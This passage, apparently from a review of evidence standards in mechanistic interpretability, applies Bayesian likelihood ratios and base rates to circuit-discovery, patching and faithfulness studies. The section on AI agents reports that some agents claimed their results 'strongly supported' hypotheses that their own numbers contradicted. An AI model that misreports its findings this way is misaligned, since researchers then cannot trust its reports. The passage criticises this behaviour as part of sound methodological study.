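P(E given not-H) = [P(rival 1) × P(E given rival 1) + P(rival 2) × P(E given rival 2) + …] ÷ P(not-H)

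Let H be the hypothesis that a head performs a particular operation, and suppose that H and three rival mechanisms each have a prior of 0.2 and would each produce the finding with probability 0.9. The remaining 0.2 belongs to the hypothesis that the head does nothing relevant, under which the finding has probability 0.1. The probability of the finding if H is false is the average across the other four hypotheses, weighted by their priors, which is (3 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ 0.8, or 0.70.

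| Alternative to H | P(E given the alternative) | Likelihood ratio for H |
|---|---|---|
| The head does nothing relevant | 0.10 | 9 |
| Any one of the three rivals | 0.90 | 1 |
| Everything except H | 0.70 | 1.3 |

*The priors and likelihoods are assumptions for illustration, and the other values follow from them.*

The finding raises the probability of H from 0.20 to only 0.24. A researcher who considered only H and "nothing relevant", and gave them equal priors, would have calculated 0.90.

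Repeating the experiment would barely help. Each success makes "nothing relevant" less probable, but H and its three rivals stay equally probable, so repetition can never raise the probability of H above 0.25. A different experiment could raise it from 0.24 to 0.74 if the observed result had probability 0.9 under H and 0.1 under every alternative.

### Small networks with many perfect explanations

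In most networks, nobody can list all the mechanisms that would fit the same experiments. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that meets a given standard.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways. The circuit-first search looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in them. The algorithm-first search started with a way of building XOR from simpler gates, then looked for neurons where swapping values had the effects expected from that algorithm.

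The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, which had about 536 valid interpretations each on average. The algorithm-first search tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

One neuron from another XOR network shows where some of these interpretations come from. To treat its activation as a 0 or a 1, a researcher must choose a cutoff. With a cutoff of −0.003, the neuron is a NAND gate, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1. With a cutoff of 0.321, it is a NOR gate, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Its activation must therefore fall between the two cutoffs when exactly one input is 1. The NAND label groups this case with both inputs being 0, while the NOR label groups it with both being 1. Méloux and colleagues count the two labels as parts of incompatible explanations, but they could also be two incomplete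 descriptions of one computation. The totals probably overstate the number of distinct mechanisms.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so networks trained on more tasks may have fewer explanations.

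Larger networks can't be searched in full, so in a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues searched only the last few layers. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. They acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

A test can provide substantial evidence for an explanation even if several others also pass it. For one XOR network, a search of all 56 formulas up to a certain depth found four with perfect mappings. If exactly one formula is right, the right one always passes, and all 56 start out equally probable, then passing raises a formula's probability from 1/56 to 1/4, a factor of 14. The likelihood ratio is about 18, but the formula is still probably wrong.

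### Maps flexible enough to fit any network

Algorithm-first searches in larger networks often use distributed alignment search, which assumes that the network represents each variable linearly. The formal definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, so a researcher could instead convert activations into new coordinates with any reversible function, swap some of those coordinates between inputs, and convert the result back.

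In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task, if the map between them can be arbitrarily flexible. The main further assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, at every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

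In the proof, the activations still identify their inputs, so the map can send each combination of swapped values to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The network then passes every test, but only because of how the map was built.

Experiments suggest that researchers can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for identifying indirect objects, which uses one variable to record the order of the names, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps tracked the model's performance much more closely.

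If H is "the trained model uses this algorithm" and E is "a flexible map reaches nearly perfect accuracy", then P(E given not-H) is close to 1, because flexible maps also reach that accuracy on untrained models. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 too. A successful linear map is better evidence, but only if there is reason to believe the network represents the variable linearly. Without such a reason, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

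The flexible maps had low accuracy on test prompts with names that were absent from training, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names. Requiring success on new names should therefore lower the false-positive rate. How much a success would then support H also depends on how often maps of genuine mechanisms pass this test, and these experiments don't establish that.

### Two pathways that are each sufficient

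*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same experiments. Underspecification means many models predict the data equally well. It mainly affects probes and sparse autoencoders, and restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can reduce it. Overdetermination means the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. It mainly affects ablation and patching, and reducing it requires more informative interventions.

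A tiny network can show how overdetermination misleads researchers. Components A and B both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the network outputs the larger of their values. If a researcher sets either component to zero, the other still gives the right output every time. "The output copies A" and "the output copies B" are therefore both perfectly faithful explanations, and neither contains an unnecessary part.

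Swapping values between inputs shows that both hypotheses are wrong. Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher replaces A's value with a 0 from another run. "The output copies A" predicts 0, but B still carries a 1, so the output is 1. Across the four combinations of original and swapped values, this hypothesis is right three times, while the hypothesis that the output is the larger of A and B is right all four times.

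The two simplest faithful explanations are both wrong here, so choosing the simplest would not have worked. Simplicity also gives no reason to prefer one of the two over the other, because exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses an example with this kind of symmetry to argue that the simplest explanation isn't always unique. It recommends reporting every explanation that fits, or a probability for each, instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

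### What patching one component at a time can miss

Researchers often patch one component at a time, then combine the results into an account of a whole circuit. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out which interactions between components this procedure cannot detect.

Suppose component B normally copies component A, and both start at 0. Two hypotheses for the output are A + B and A + B + A × (B − A).

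| Intervention | A | B | Output under the first hypothesis | Output under the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, so B changes too | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch both | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

*All values follow from the two formulas, which are made up for illustration.*

The extra term is zero if B copies A or if A is at its normal value. Patching a single component always leaves at least one of these conditions true, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is exactly 1 however many single patches a researcher runs.

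Kadu and colleagues calculated how common such blind spots are when components are affinely related, meaning that one component's value is a multiple of another's plus a constant. They considered all hypotheses whose output is a polynomial of degree three or less. With two components, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients. Single patches can determine at most 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 3 of the 10 dimensions (30%) undetectable. With five components, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and single patches determine 16 combinations, which leaves 71.4% of the dimensions undetectable.

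These figures apply to idealised connections. If the connection involves normalisation, the blind spots start at terms of degree five. If it involves a softmax (the function that produces attention weights), no polynomial term is completely hidden.

In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models, single patches always gave some evidence about every hypothesis of degree three or less, but their evidence about the interaction predicted from the connection was often weak. In 171 runs, patching both components produced a mean squared difference between hypotheses with and without this interaction that was more than ten times larger than patching one. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected L from each measurement is proportional to this difference, so single patches in these runs would need more than ten times as many measurements to provide the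 same evidence. Kadu and colleagues designed this analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs shared prompts.

They also proposed a four-point test, which measures whether one component's effect changes when another component changes:

contrast = output with both changed − output with only A changed − output with only B changed + output with neither changed

"Only A changed" here means the researcher holds B at its normal value instead of letting it respond. If A and B simply add their effects, the contrast is zero. In the table's example, holding B at 0 while A is 2 gives an output of 2 under the first hypothesis and −2 under the second, so the contrasts are 0 and 6.

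Kadu and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size, averaged over 256 combinations of outputs. The largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small effect in all eight sentence templates.

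The single patches could not have established this. A cubic polynomial fitted to them predicted the contrasts with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always guessing zero.

The result is good evidence that the output combines these heads' contributions almost additively. But the test fixes what the name mover writes, so it can't show whether S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention, which is their proposed role in the circuit. Kadu and colleagues had also planned to compare these heads with early heads that have no known role in the task, but the comparison was inconclusive because most of the contrasts for the early heads were too small to separate clearly from numerical error. Their preregistered rule required every criterion to pass, so they treat the whole result as exploratory.

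### Whether faithfulness picks the better circuit

When several circuits are available, researchers usually prefer the most faithful one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this practice on pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They defined the better circuit in each pair as the one that more often gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts.

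Among circuits found by four automated methods on four language-model tasks, faithfulness was higher for the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The same error occurred in some pairs that Geng and colleagues created by swapping parts of published circuits for other components. On a task about comparing years, the error rate was 4.4% when they replaced signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, and 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros.

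These rates give an upper limit on how strongly a higher faithfulness score supports the claim that one circuit is better than another.

| Comparison | Pairs ranked wrongly | Largest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Edited circuits, signals from other prompts | 4.4% | 22 |
| Automated circuits, method with fewest errors | 13.2% | 6.6 |
| Automated circuits, method with most errors | 24.4% | 3.1 |
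| Edited circuits, zeros | 53.4% | 0.9 |

*The error rates are measurements from Geng and colleagues. The first and last rows are for the year-comparison task. The ratios are calculated as (1 − error rate) ÷ error rate, and would be lower if some pairs were tied.*

When signals were replaced with zeros, a higher score was slight evidence that the circuit was worse. Geng and colleagues think this is partly because the replaced signals give the circuit's components inputs unlike those in the intact network. Restoring some of the original signals removed 96 of 100 errors. They had chosen those errors for being persistent, so we can't infer what share of all errors has this cause.

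In this study, a "better" circuit is one that agrees with the model more often, but two circuits could agree equally often while only one reflects how the model works. Measuring agreement also involved replacing signals outside the circuit, always with signals from other prompts. The large error rate with zeros therefore partly reflects a disagreement between replacing signals with zeros and replacing them with signals from other prompts.

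### Unstated assumptions

To infer a single mechanism from a finding, researchers need identification assumptions, which rule out the other mechanisms that would fit. In Bayesian terms, such an assumption gives some rival mechanisms a prior of zero. In the example with three rivals, giving them a prior of zero would raise the likelihood ratio from 1.3 to 9 without any new data.

Lin and Liu extended their audit of ten interpretability papers to 30, with two people coding each paper independently. They report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, not full texts. An abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one, so this result is very little evidence that the papers lacked them.

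The original audit also found no such section, and it is more informative because it included searches of the main text. Six of the ten papers did discuss some of their assumptions. If 30% of papers had such a section, there would be only about a 3% chance that ten papers chosen at random would all lack one. But Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them.

Abstracts are better evidence for another of their findings, that researchers often present a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what would make the score support it. They found this in 19 of the 30 papers under a strict rule and 26 under a lenient one. The 19 included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching, where published criticism may have made researchers more careful.

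Lin and Liu want authors to state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They recognise that sections like this could become boilerplate. A short list of rival mechanisms, with a rough probability of the finding under each, would be harder to write by rote and would let readers apply their own priors.

### Simplicity and coarser hypotheses

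Scientists rarely wait for the evidence to eliminate every rival. They also prefer simpler explanations, which a Bayesian can represent with higher priors. Suppose H is simpler than its three rivals and has a prior of 0.5, while each rival has 0.1 and "nothing relevant" keeps 0.2. With the same likelihoods as before, the finding raises H to 0.61. H is now clearly ahead, but it is still five times as probable as each rival, just as it was before the experiment.

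Simplicity can therefore justify a verdict, but that justification doesn't come from the experiment. The verdict also depends on whether trained networks tend to use simple mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring circuits with fewer parts still left more than one explanation of their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account.

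A more promising reply is to claim less. If four mechanisms fit the experiments equally well, a researcher can claim that one of them is correct without saying which.

| Hypothesis | Prior | P(E given hypothesis) | P(E given its negation) | Posterior | D | Posterior ÷ prior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| H or one of its three rivals | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 9 |

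*The priors and likelihoods are those assumed for the three-rival example, and the other values follow from them.*

After the finding, the coarser hypothesis is very probable, and it gets more support than the more specific one as measured by D and L. R is the same for both hypotheses, as it was for the claim that certain layers mediate factual recall with and without the added storage claim.

Sometimes there may be nothing more specific to find than the coarser description. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and the prompts used either common or rare tokens. Different token frequencies gave different sets of connections, but connections found with only one frequency also improved performance on the others. In every model except the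 smallest, a core shared across most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Repeated extractions at the same frequency also gave different circuits. Since circuits are likely to differ in structure even when the mechanism is the same, such differences are weak evidence of different mechanisms. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed accuracy differences below about one to three percentage points, depending on the model, or specialisation inside individual components.

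Whether a coarse hypothesis is enough depends on its intended use. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, so several can be acceptable at once. "The output is A + B" and its rival with the extra term are equally good for someone who will only change one component. Anyone who plans to change both needs to know which hypothesis is right, and would have to patch both components to find out.

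## What the rate of spurious findings implies

Interpretability researchers often scan every attention head or connection in a network and report the ones that pass a threshold. How much to trust one of these findings depends on both the quality of the test and how many of the scanned components mattered.

### The share of hits that are true

Three quantities determine what share of a scan's hits are true. The base rate is the share of scanned hypotheses that are true. The detection rate is the probability that the test flags a true hypothesis, and the false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a false one.

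share of hits that are true = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a group of hypotheses. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) uses an equivalent formula to argue that most positive findings in many areas of medicine are wrong. In one example, a study tests 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, ten of which have one. With a detection rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a hit raises the probability of a link 12 times, but only from 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000.

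*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) points out that Bayes' theorem is simpler in odds form, where the likelihood ratio of a hit is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate.

### Scanning GPT-2 small

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small provides a base rate. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues also give the circuit's size as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, which implies about 2,360 pairs in total. Suppose a scan of either heads or pairs has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05.

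| What the scan counts | Base rate | True hits | False hits | Share true | D | Share true ÷ base rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.18 | 21 | 6 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 4.3 | 16 |
| Pairs of head and position | 0.011 | 21 | 117 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 13.7 | 16 |

*The base rates come from the circuit that Wang and colleagues published. The detection and false-positive rates are assumptions for illustration, and the other values follow from them.*

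D is higher for a hit on a head, R is higher for a hit on a pair, and L is the same for both. A reader who relied on R could easily overlook that 85% of the hits on pairs are false.

A hit on a head would need a likelihood ratio of about 86 to reach a posterior of 0.95, and a hit on a pair would need one of about 1,700. At the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.9% for heads and 0.05% for pairs. Both scans would then produce about one false hit for every 19 true ones.

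One set of measurements suggests that the assumed rates are realistic for the better methods. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran six automated methods on this task and compared each method's top 15 components with a list of 15 heads based on the published circuit. Three related methods each found nine or ten of the listed heads. The other five or six components in each method's top 15 came from the remaining 141 of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs. These counts give a detection rate of 0.60–0.67, a false-positive rate of about 4% and a likelihood ratio of 14 to 19.

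The other methods did worse. One found only two of the heads, and another found none, although its circuit scored well on both of the study's faithfulness tests. In these rates, every pick outside the list counts as false, but the list is shorter than the full circuit of 26 heads, so some of those picks may belong to the circuit.

### Choosing a reference class

The scan of heads and the scan of pairs draw their base rates from different groups of hypotheses, called reference classes. L was the same for both only because the table assumed the same false-positive rate, which is doubtful. When a researcher patches in activations from a prompt that differs only in its names, patching at any token before the first name changes nothing, because the prompts are identical up to that point and attention in GPT-2 covers only the current and earlier tokens. Pairs at those positions therefore cannot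 produce false hits.

In the extreme case, if all the additional pairs were this easy to rule out, the scan of pairs would have the same six false hits as the scan of heads. Its base rate would still be 1.1%, but its false-positive rate would fall to 0.25%, its likelihood ratio would rise to about 317, and 78% of its hits would be true, the same as for heads. The base rate and the false-positive rate must therefore come from the same class. Combining a base rate for pairs with a false-positive rate measured on heads would make the hits look far less reliable than they are.

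The natural reference class is whatever the researcher scanned, described at the same level of detail as the claim. The class is heads if the claim is that a head matters somewhere in the prompt, and pairs of a head and a token position if the claim is that the head matters at the last token. The base rate also depends on which hypotheses count as true. Eight of the 26 heads are backups that normally contribute little, and leaving them out lowers the base rate to 12.5% and the share of hits that are true to 70%.

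The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects to this reasoning in *TragiComedy hour* (2016). She argues that even if half the hypotheses in a pool are true, it doesn't follow that a particular one has a probability of 0.5. One can also get almost any share of true findings by changing how one describes the pool. And a field could achieve a high share by testing only safe hypotheses. Mayo contrasts this with the work of Stanley Prusiner, who spent ten years on failed experiments before showing that prions, which contain no genetic material, can transmit disease.

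A reader who has to decide whether to believe a positive result needs a base rate. *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests* (Mayo and Morey, 2017) concludes that base rates are irrelevant to evaluating a statistical test, but this is right only about the quality of the test.

Mayo does accept the screening model for large automated searches, such as those in genetics, and a scan of 144 heads is a similar search. The objection is stronger for heads that researchers have studied in detail. The name movers, for example, are known to attend to names and copy them, so they are no longer random draws from the scan's hits, and 78% is the wrong probability for them.

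*Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier, 2025) finds that classical statisticians and Bayesians disagree less about base rates than the debate suggests. When everyone knows how common a disease is, both use that figure. Classical statisticians do without priors when the available information doesn't justify any particular one. Interpretability is closer to this second situation when the task and model are new. The figure of 26 heads became available only when the research was finished, and a researcher starting on another task would have to borrow a base rate from a small number of published circuits. Those circuits may be unrepresentative, since researchers are probably more likely to publish tidy ones. It would be sensible to report the share of true hits for a range of base rates.

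### Correcting for multiple tests

Suppose none of the 144 heads has anything to do with a task. With a false-positive rate of 0.05 and independent tests, the probability of at least one hit is

1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴ = 0.9994

and the expected number of hits is about seven. "The scan found some heads" is therefore almost no evidence that the task has any dedicated heads at all.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.00035, and the probability of any false hit is then at most 5%. The correction also lowers the detection rate. If that rate fell from 0.8 to, say, 0.5, the scan would find 13 of the 26 heads, and more than 99% of its hits would be true. A head's absence from the list would be weaker evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of only 2 to 1 instead of 4.75 to 1.

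The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false hits among all hits. Setting this limit at 5% amounts to requiring an average posterior of at least 0.95 across the hits. The procedure becomes more lenient as more components pass.

Both corrections account only for chance, and they need valid p-values. If patching produces activations the network never normally computes, a head that plays no part in the behavior can have a large, repeatable effect, and its p-value will be tiny. The corrections also cover only the tests the researcher counts. Someone who tried three metrics and four sets of prompts before settling on one combination has run up to 12 scans of 144 heads.

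### Bias and the dispute over Ioannidis's model

Ioannidis represents problems of this kind with a bias term, u, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but end up reported as positive. Both rates then rise:

detection rate with bias = detection rate + u × (1 − detection rate)

false-positive rate with bias = false-positive rate + u × (1 − false-positive rate)

If we assume u is 0.1, the likelihood ratio of a hit in the GPT-2 scan falls from 16 to 5.7. The share of hits that are true falls from 78% to 55% for heads and from 15% to 6% for pairs. The Bonferroni correction no longer helps, because it lowers the detection rate and still leaves the share for heads at 55%.

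Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, say this term makes the argument partly circular. With u at 0.1, even a perfect test has a likelihood ratio of only 10, so no study can provide strong evidence. In Ioannidis's examples, the only kinds of study whose findings end up more than 50% likely to be true are those that started at 50% or higher. They also object that the calculations use only whether a result is significant, so a p-value of 0.001 counts the same as one of 0.05.

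Ioannidis (2007) replied under the same title that the equations work with any threshold and that the ceiling is a useful result. However good the test, the share of true findings cannot exceed

1 − u ÷ (prior odds + u)

In the GPT-2 scan, with bias (u) at 0.1, the chance that a hit is true is at most 69% for heads and 10% for pairs. A hit can be more likely true than false only if bias is smaller than the prior odds.

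For large effects, Goodman and Greenland have the stronger argument. A convenient choice of prompts might push a borderline head over the threshold, but is unlikely to produce a head whose removal halves the logit difference. A single value of u for all hits is therefore too high for the strongest and probably too low for the weakest. The 78% is also an average, and a hit far above the threshold should be more reliable than that.

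Goodman and Greenland also disagree with Ioannidis about popular research areas, where he concluded that findings are less likely to be true. Suppose ten teams scan GPT-2 small independently, with the rates assumed above and no bias. As Goodman and Greenland insist, each team's findings are as reliable as before, and 78% of the heads on its list are true findings. The heads flagged by at least one team include all 26 true ones and about 47 false ones, so 35% of the combined list is true. Ioannidis's formula describes this combined list, which is what readers would see if each team published only its hits.

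If the teams published their complete results, readers could check which hits recur. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, show that replication raises the share of findings that are true. In the GPT-2 scan, if the teams' errors are independent, hits from two specified teams would have a combined likelihood ratio of 256, which gives a posterior of 98% for a head and 74% for a pair. However, Moonesinghe and colleagues also cite a survey of reported links between genes and diseases in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

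Another criticism is that hypotheses aren't simply true or false. Most heads have some effect on almost any output, so with enough prompts nearly all of them would differ significantly from zero. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, replaced Ioannidis's two categories with a continuous range of effect sizes and counted a hypothesis as true only if its effect exceeded a minimum size. For well-run clinical trials with even prior odds, the share of true findings fell from 85% to 76% when effects followed a normal distribution centred on zero, because many of those effects lie just below the minimum and are easily mistaken for larger ones. Ioannidis's conclusion still held, given the other assumptions. A scan of heads should therefore state the smallest effect that would matter.

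### How much circuits depend on the analysis

The false-positive rate of 0.05 is an assumption, and measuring it would be better. Several recent studies measure how interpretability results go wrong, but most don't provide this rate.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much automatically discovered circuits vary. For three standard tasks and three language models with up to about a billion parameters, they resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the whole search each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Overlap was about 0.8 when they used newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts instead of resampling.

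Changing the method mattered more in some cases. In one Llama model, the overlap between a circuit found with one group of settings and a typical circuit for the same task was as low as 0.07. Part of the variation is real, since even when the researchers measured each connection's effect exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. A common fast approximation made the standard deviation larger than the mean.

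Several explanations fit the finding that 28% of connections don't recur, so we can't assume that those connections are false positives. Every connection might be real, with a detection rate of 0.72. Or 90% might be real, with a detection rate of 0.8, while the false ones almost never recur. Or all of them might be artefacts of a flaw that recurs 72% of the time. A single circuit from one dataset is therefore an unreliable list of connections, but the instability doesn't show which ones are wrong. Méloux and colleagues similarly say that instability is consistent with there being no unique circuit but doesn't prove it.

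Overlap also depends on the unit of analysis. Seth and colleagues found overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 between circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, across six models and two tasks. A model has far fewer heads than connections, so circuits made of whole components have fewer ways to differ.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about one model. Mahale analysed GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, varying seven choices, including the ablation method, the altered prompts and the scoring metric, and using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, describing which layers contributed most and how widely the circuit was spread.

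Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers (41% of circuits), and the next most common attributed it to late layers (28%). Using the same metric, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement only to 59%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, analysts would disagree about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the methods do detect something real.

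If exactly one of the nine statements that appeared is correct, at least 59% of the circuits led to a wrong one, and at most 41% of the findings for this model and task are true. The 59% isn't a false-positive rate, because nobody knows which statement is correct and the study included no model for which a given statement was known to be false. The assumption that exactly one statement is correct is also questionable. The published circuit has important heads in both early and late layers, so the question of which layers contribute most may not have a single answer.

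The risk of a spurious finding is greatest when an analyst can choose among these options after seeing the results. If someone ran five independent analyses of each head and reported any that succeeded, an assumed false-positive rate of 0.05 would rise to 0.23. In the scan of heads, the share of hits that are true would fall from 78% to 49%. Real analyses of the same data are correlated, so the increase in false positives would usually be smaller.

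### Errors of attribution patching

For one source of error, researchers have a clear standard for comparison. Activation patching requires a separate run of the network for every component, so large scans often use a shortcut called attribution patching. It estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which describes how the output responds to very small changes:

estimated effect = gradient × change in activation

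Attribution patching's estimate is exact if the output responds linearly to the patch. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that most of the error comes from curvature in the rest of the network, not in the patched component. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects.

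These errors can be converted into false-positive rates if we treat activation patching's results as the truth. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. If it also selects 20 heads, one of the other 124 is a false positive, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.8% and a likelihood ratio of about 118. On a task about comparing years, it recovered 70% of the top five heads, and the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of 1.1% and a likelihood ratio of about 65.

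These are good results for a shortcut, though individual errors can be large. One head ranked 7th under activation patching but 27th under attribution patching. The rates don't show whether activation patching itself is right, so they cannot replace the 0.05 in the scan.

They also do not carry over to other models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared estimated and measured effects in five small transformers trained on a bracket-matching task. The correlation was negative in three of them and no higher than 0.59 in the other two. McCann attributes this to gradients becoming small and noisy once training has converged.

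Zhang and Wang also devised a warning score for unreliable estimates. On the language model Pythia-410M, it flagged 40% of components. It caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates (those off by more than half), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were badly wrong. By the formula for the share of true hits, these figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were badly wrong and that the score wrongly flagged 31% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.9. A flag is therefore a reason to check an estimate by activation patching, not to discard it. The absence of a flag is more informative, since only about 3% of unflagged estimates were badly wrong.

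### Findings produced by AI agents

AI agents can now plan an interpretability study, write the code and report the results. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents had produced 20 of them, ten replicating published work and ten answering open-ended questions. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers. Another AI agent reran the code and worked through a checklist, and human experts did the same independently. The agent and the experts agreed on more than 80% of the checks.

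Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a missing significance test. These figures overstate the problems, because the checklist counted missing software packages and redundant code, and a project failed an item if it failed in any of three evaluation runs. Neither figure is a false-positive rate, since a project can fail such a check and still be right about the network.

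More worryingly, 23% of the projects didn't adequately justify their conclusions. One agent, asked to replicate the indirect-object circuit, concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components, but the agent still described the circuit as important. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes repeat conclusions they remember from their training data.

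In such cases, the strength of the evidence depends on whether the finding is taken to be the agent's verdict or the number its code returned. If an agent would write "strongly supports" whatever its code returned, that verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1. The −4.2% is evidence against either the circuit or the agent's implementation of it. Readers should therefore update on the numbers and give the agent's summary little weight until someone has measured its reliability.

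The rate of spurious findings would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could ask agents to test mechanisms known to be false, such as a published circuit with the roles of two groups of heads swapped, and count how often the agents report support. The same experiment with true mechanisms would give the detection rate. The agents in this study date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better, so both rates would need regular updating.

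Agents could also lower the base rate. When tests take little effort, there is less reason to choose hypotheses carefully, and Ioannidis lists less selective testing among the causes of false findings. If the base rate fell from 18% to about 1%, the share of hits that are true would drop as it does from heads to pairs, even if the agents made no mistakes.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Several of these problems arise because researchers can decide what counts as success after seeing the results. One remedy is to fix the threshold beforehand, ideally in a public plan. In the GPT-2 scan, removing an assumed bias of 0.1 would raise the share of hits that are true from 55% to 78% for heads, but only from 6% to 15% for pairs. Most hits among pairs would still be false because their base rate is very low.

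Mahale's study shows the benefits of setting criteria before the main analysis. The plan set four, and Mahale had also drafted an abstract for each outcome. One criterion was a prediction that the circuits' statements would be no more or less stable than those from random circuits. The paper reports that this prediction failed. Another required statements to differ more often than the circuits' actual performance did, by a set margin. The pooled data met this criterion, but the margin was too small at six of the ten circuit sizes. Setting the threshold in advance kept Mahale from adjusting it to fit the results, but it didn't ensure that the pooled number was the right one to examine.

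McCann's study shows a deeper limitation, because an explanation would pass one of its tests whether or not it was correct. The study set four numerical bars for a complete explanation of a small transformer, including a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and measured patching effects. McCann originally planned to make the predictions by attribution patching, but that failed badly, so McCann used integrated gradients instead. Their predictions are mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effects, apart from rounding. The explanation then passed this test, but passing had a likelihood ratio of 1.

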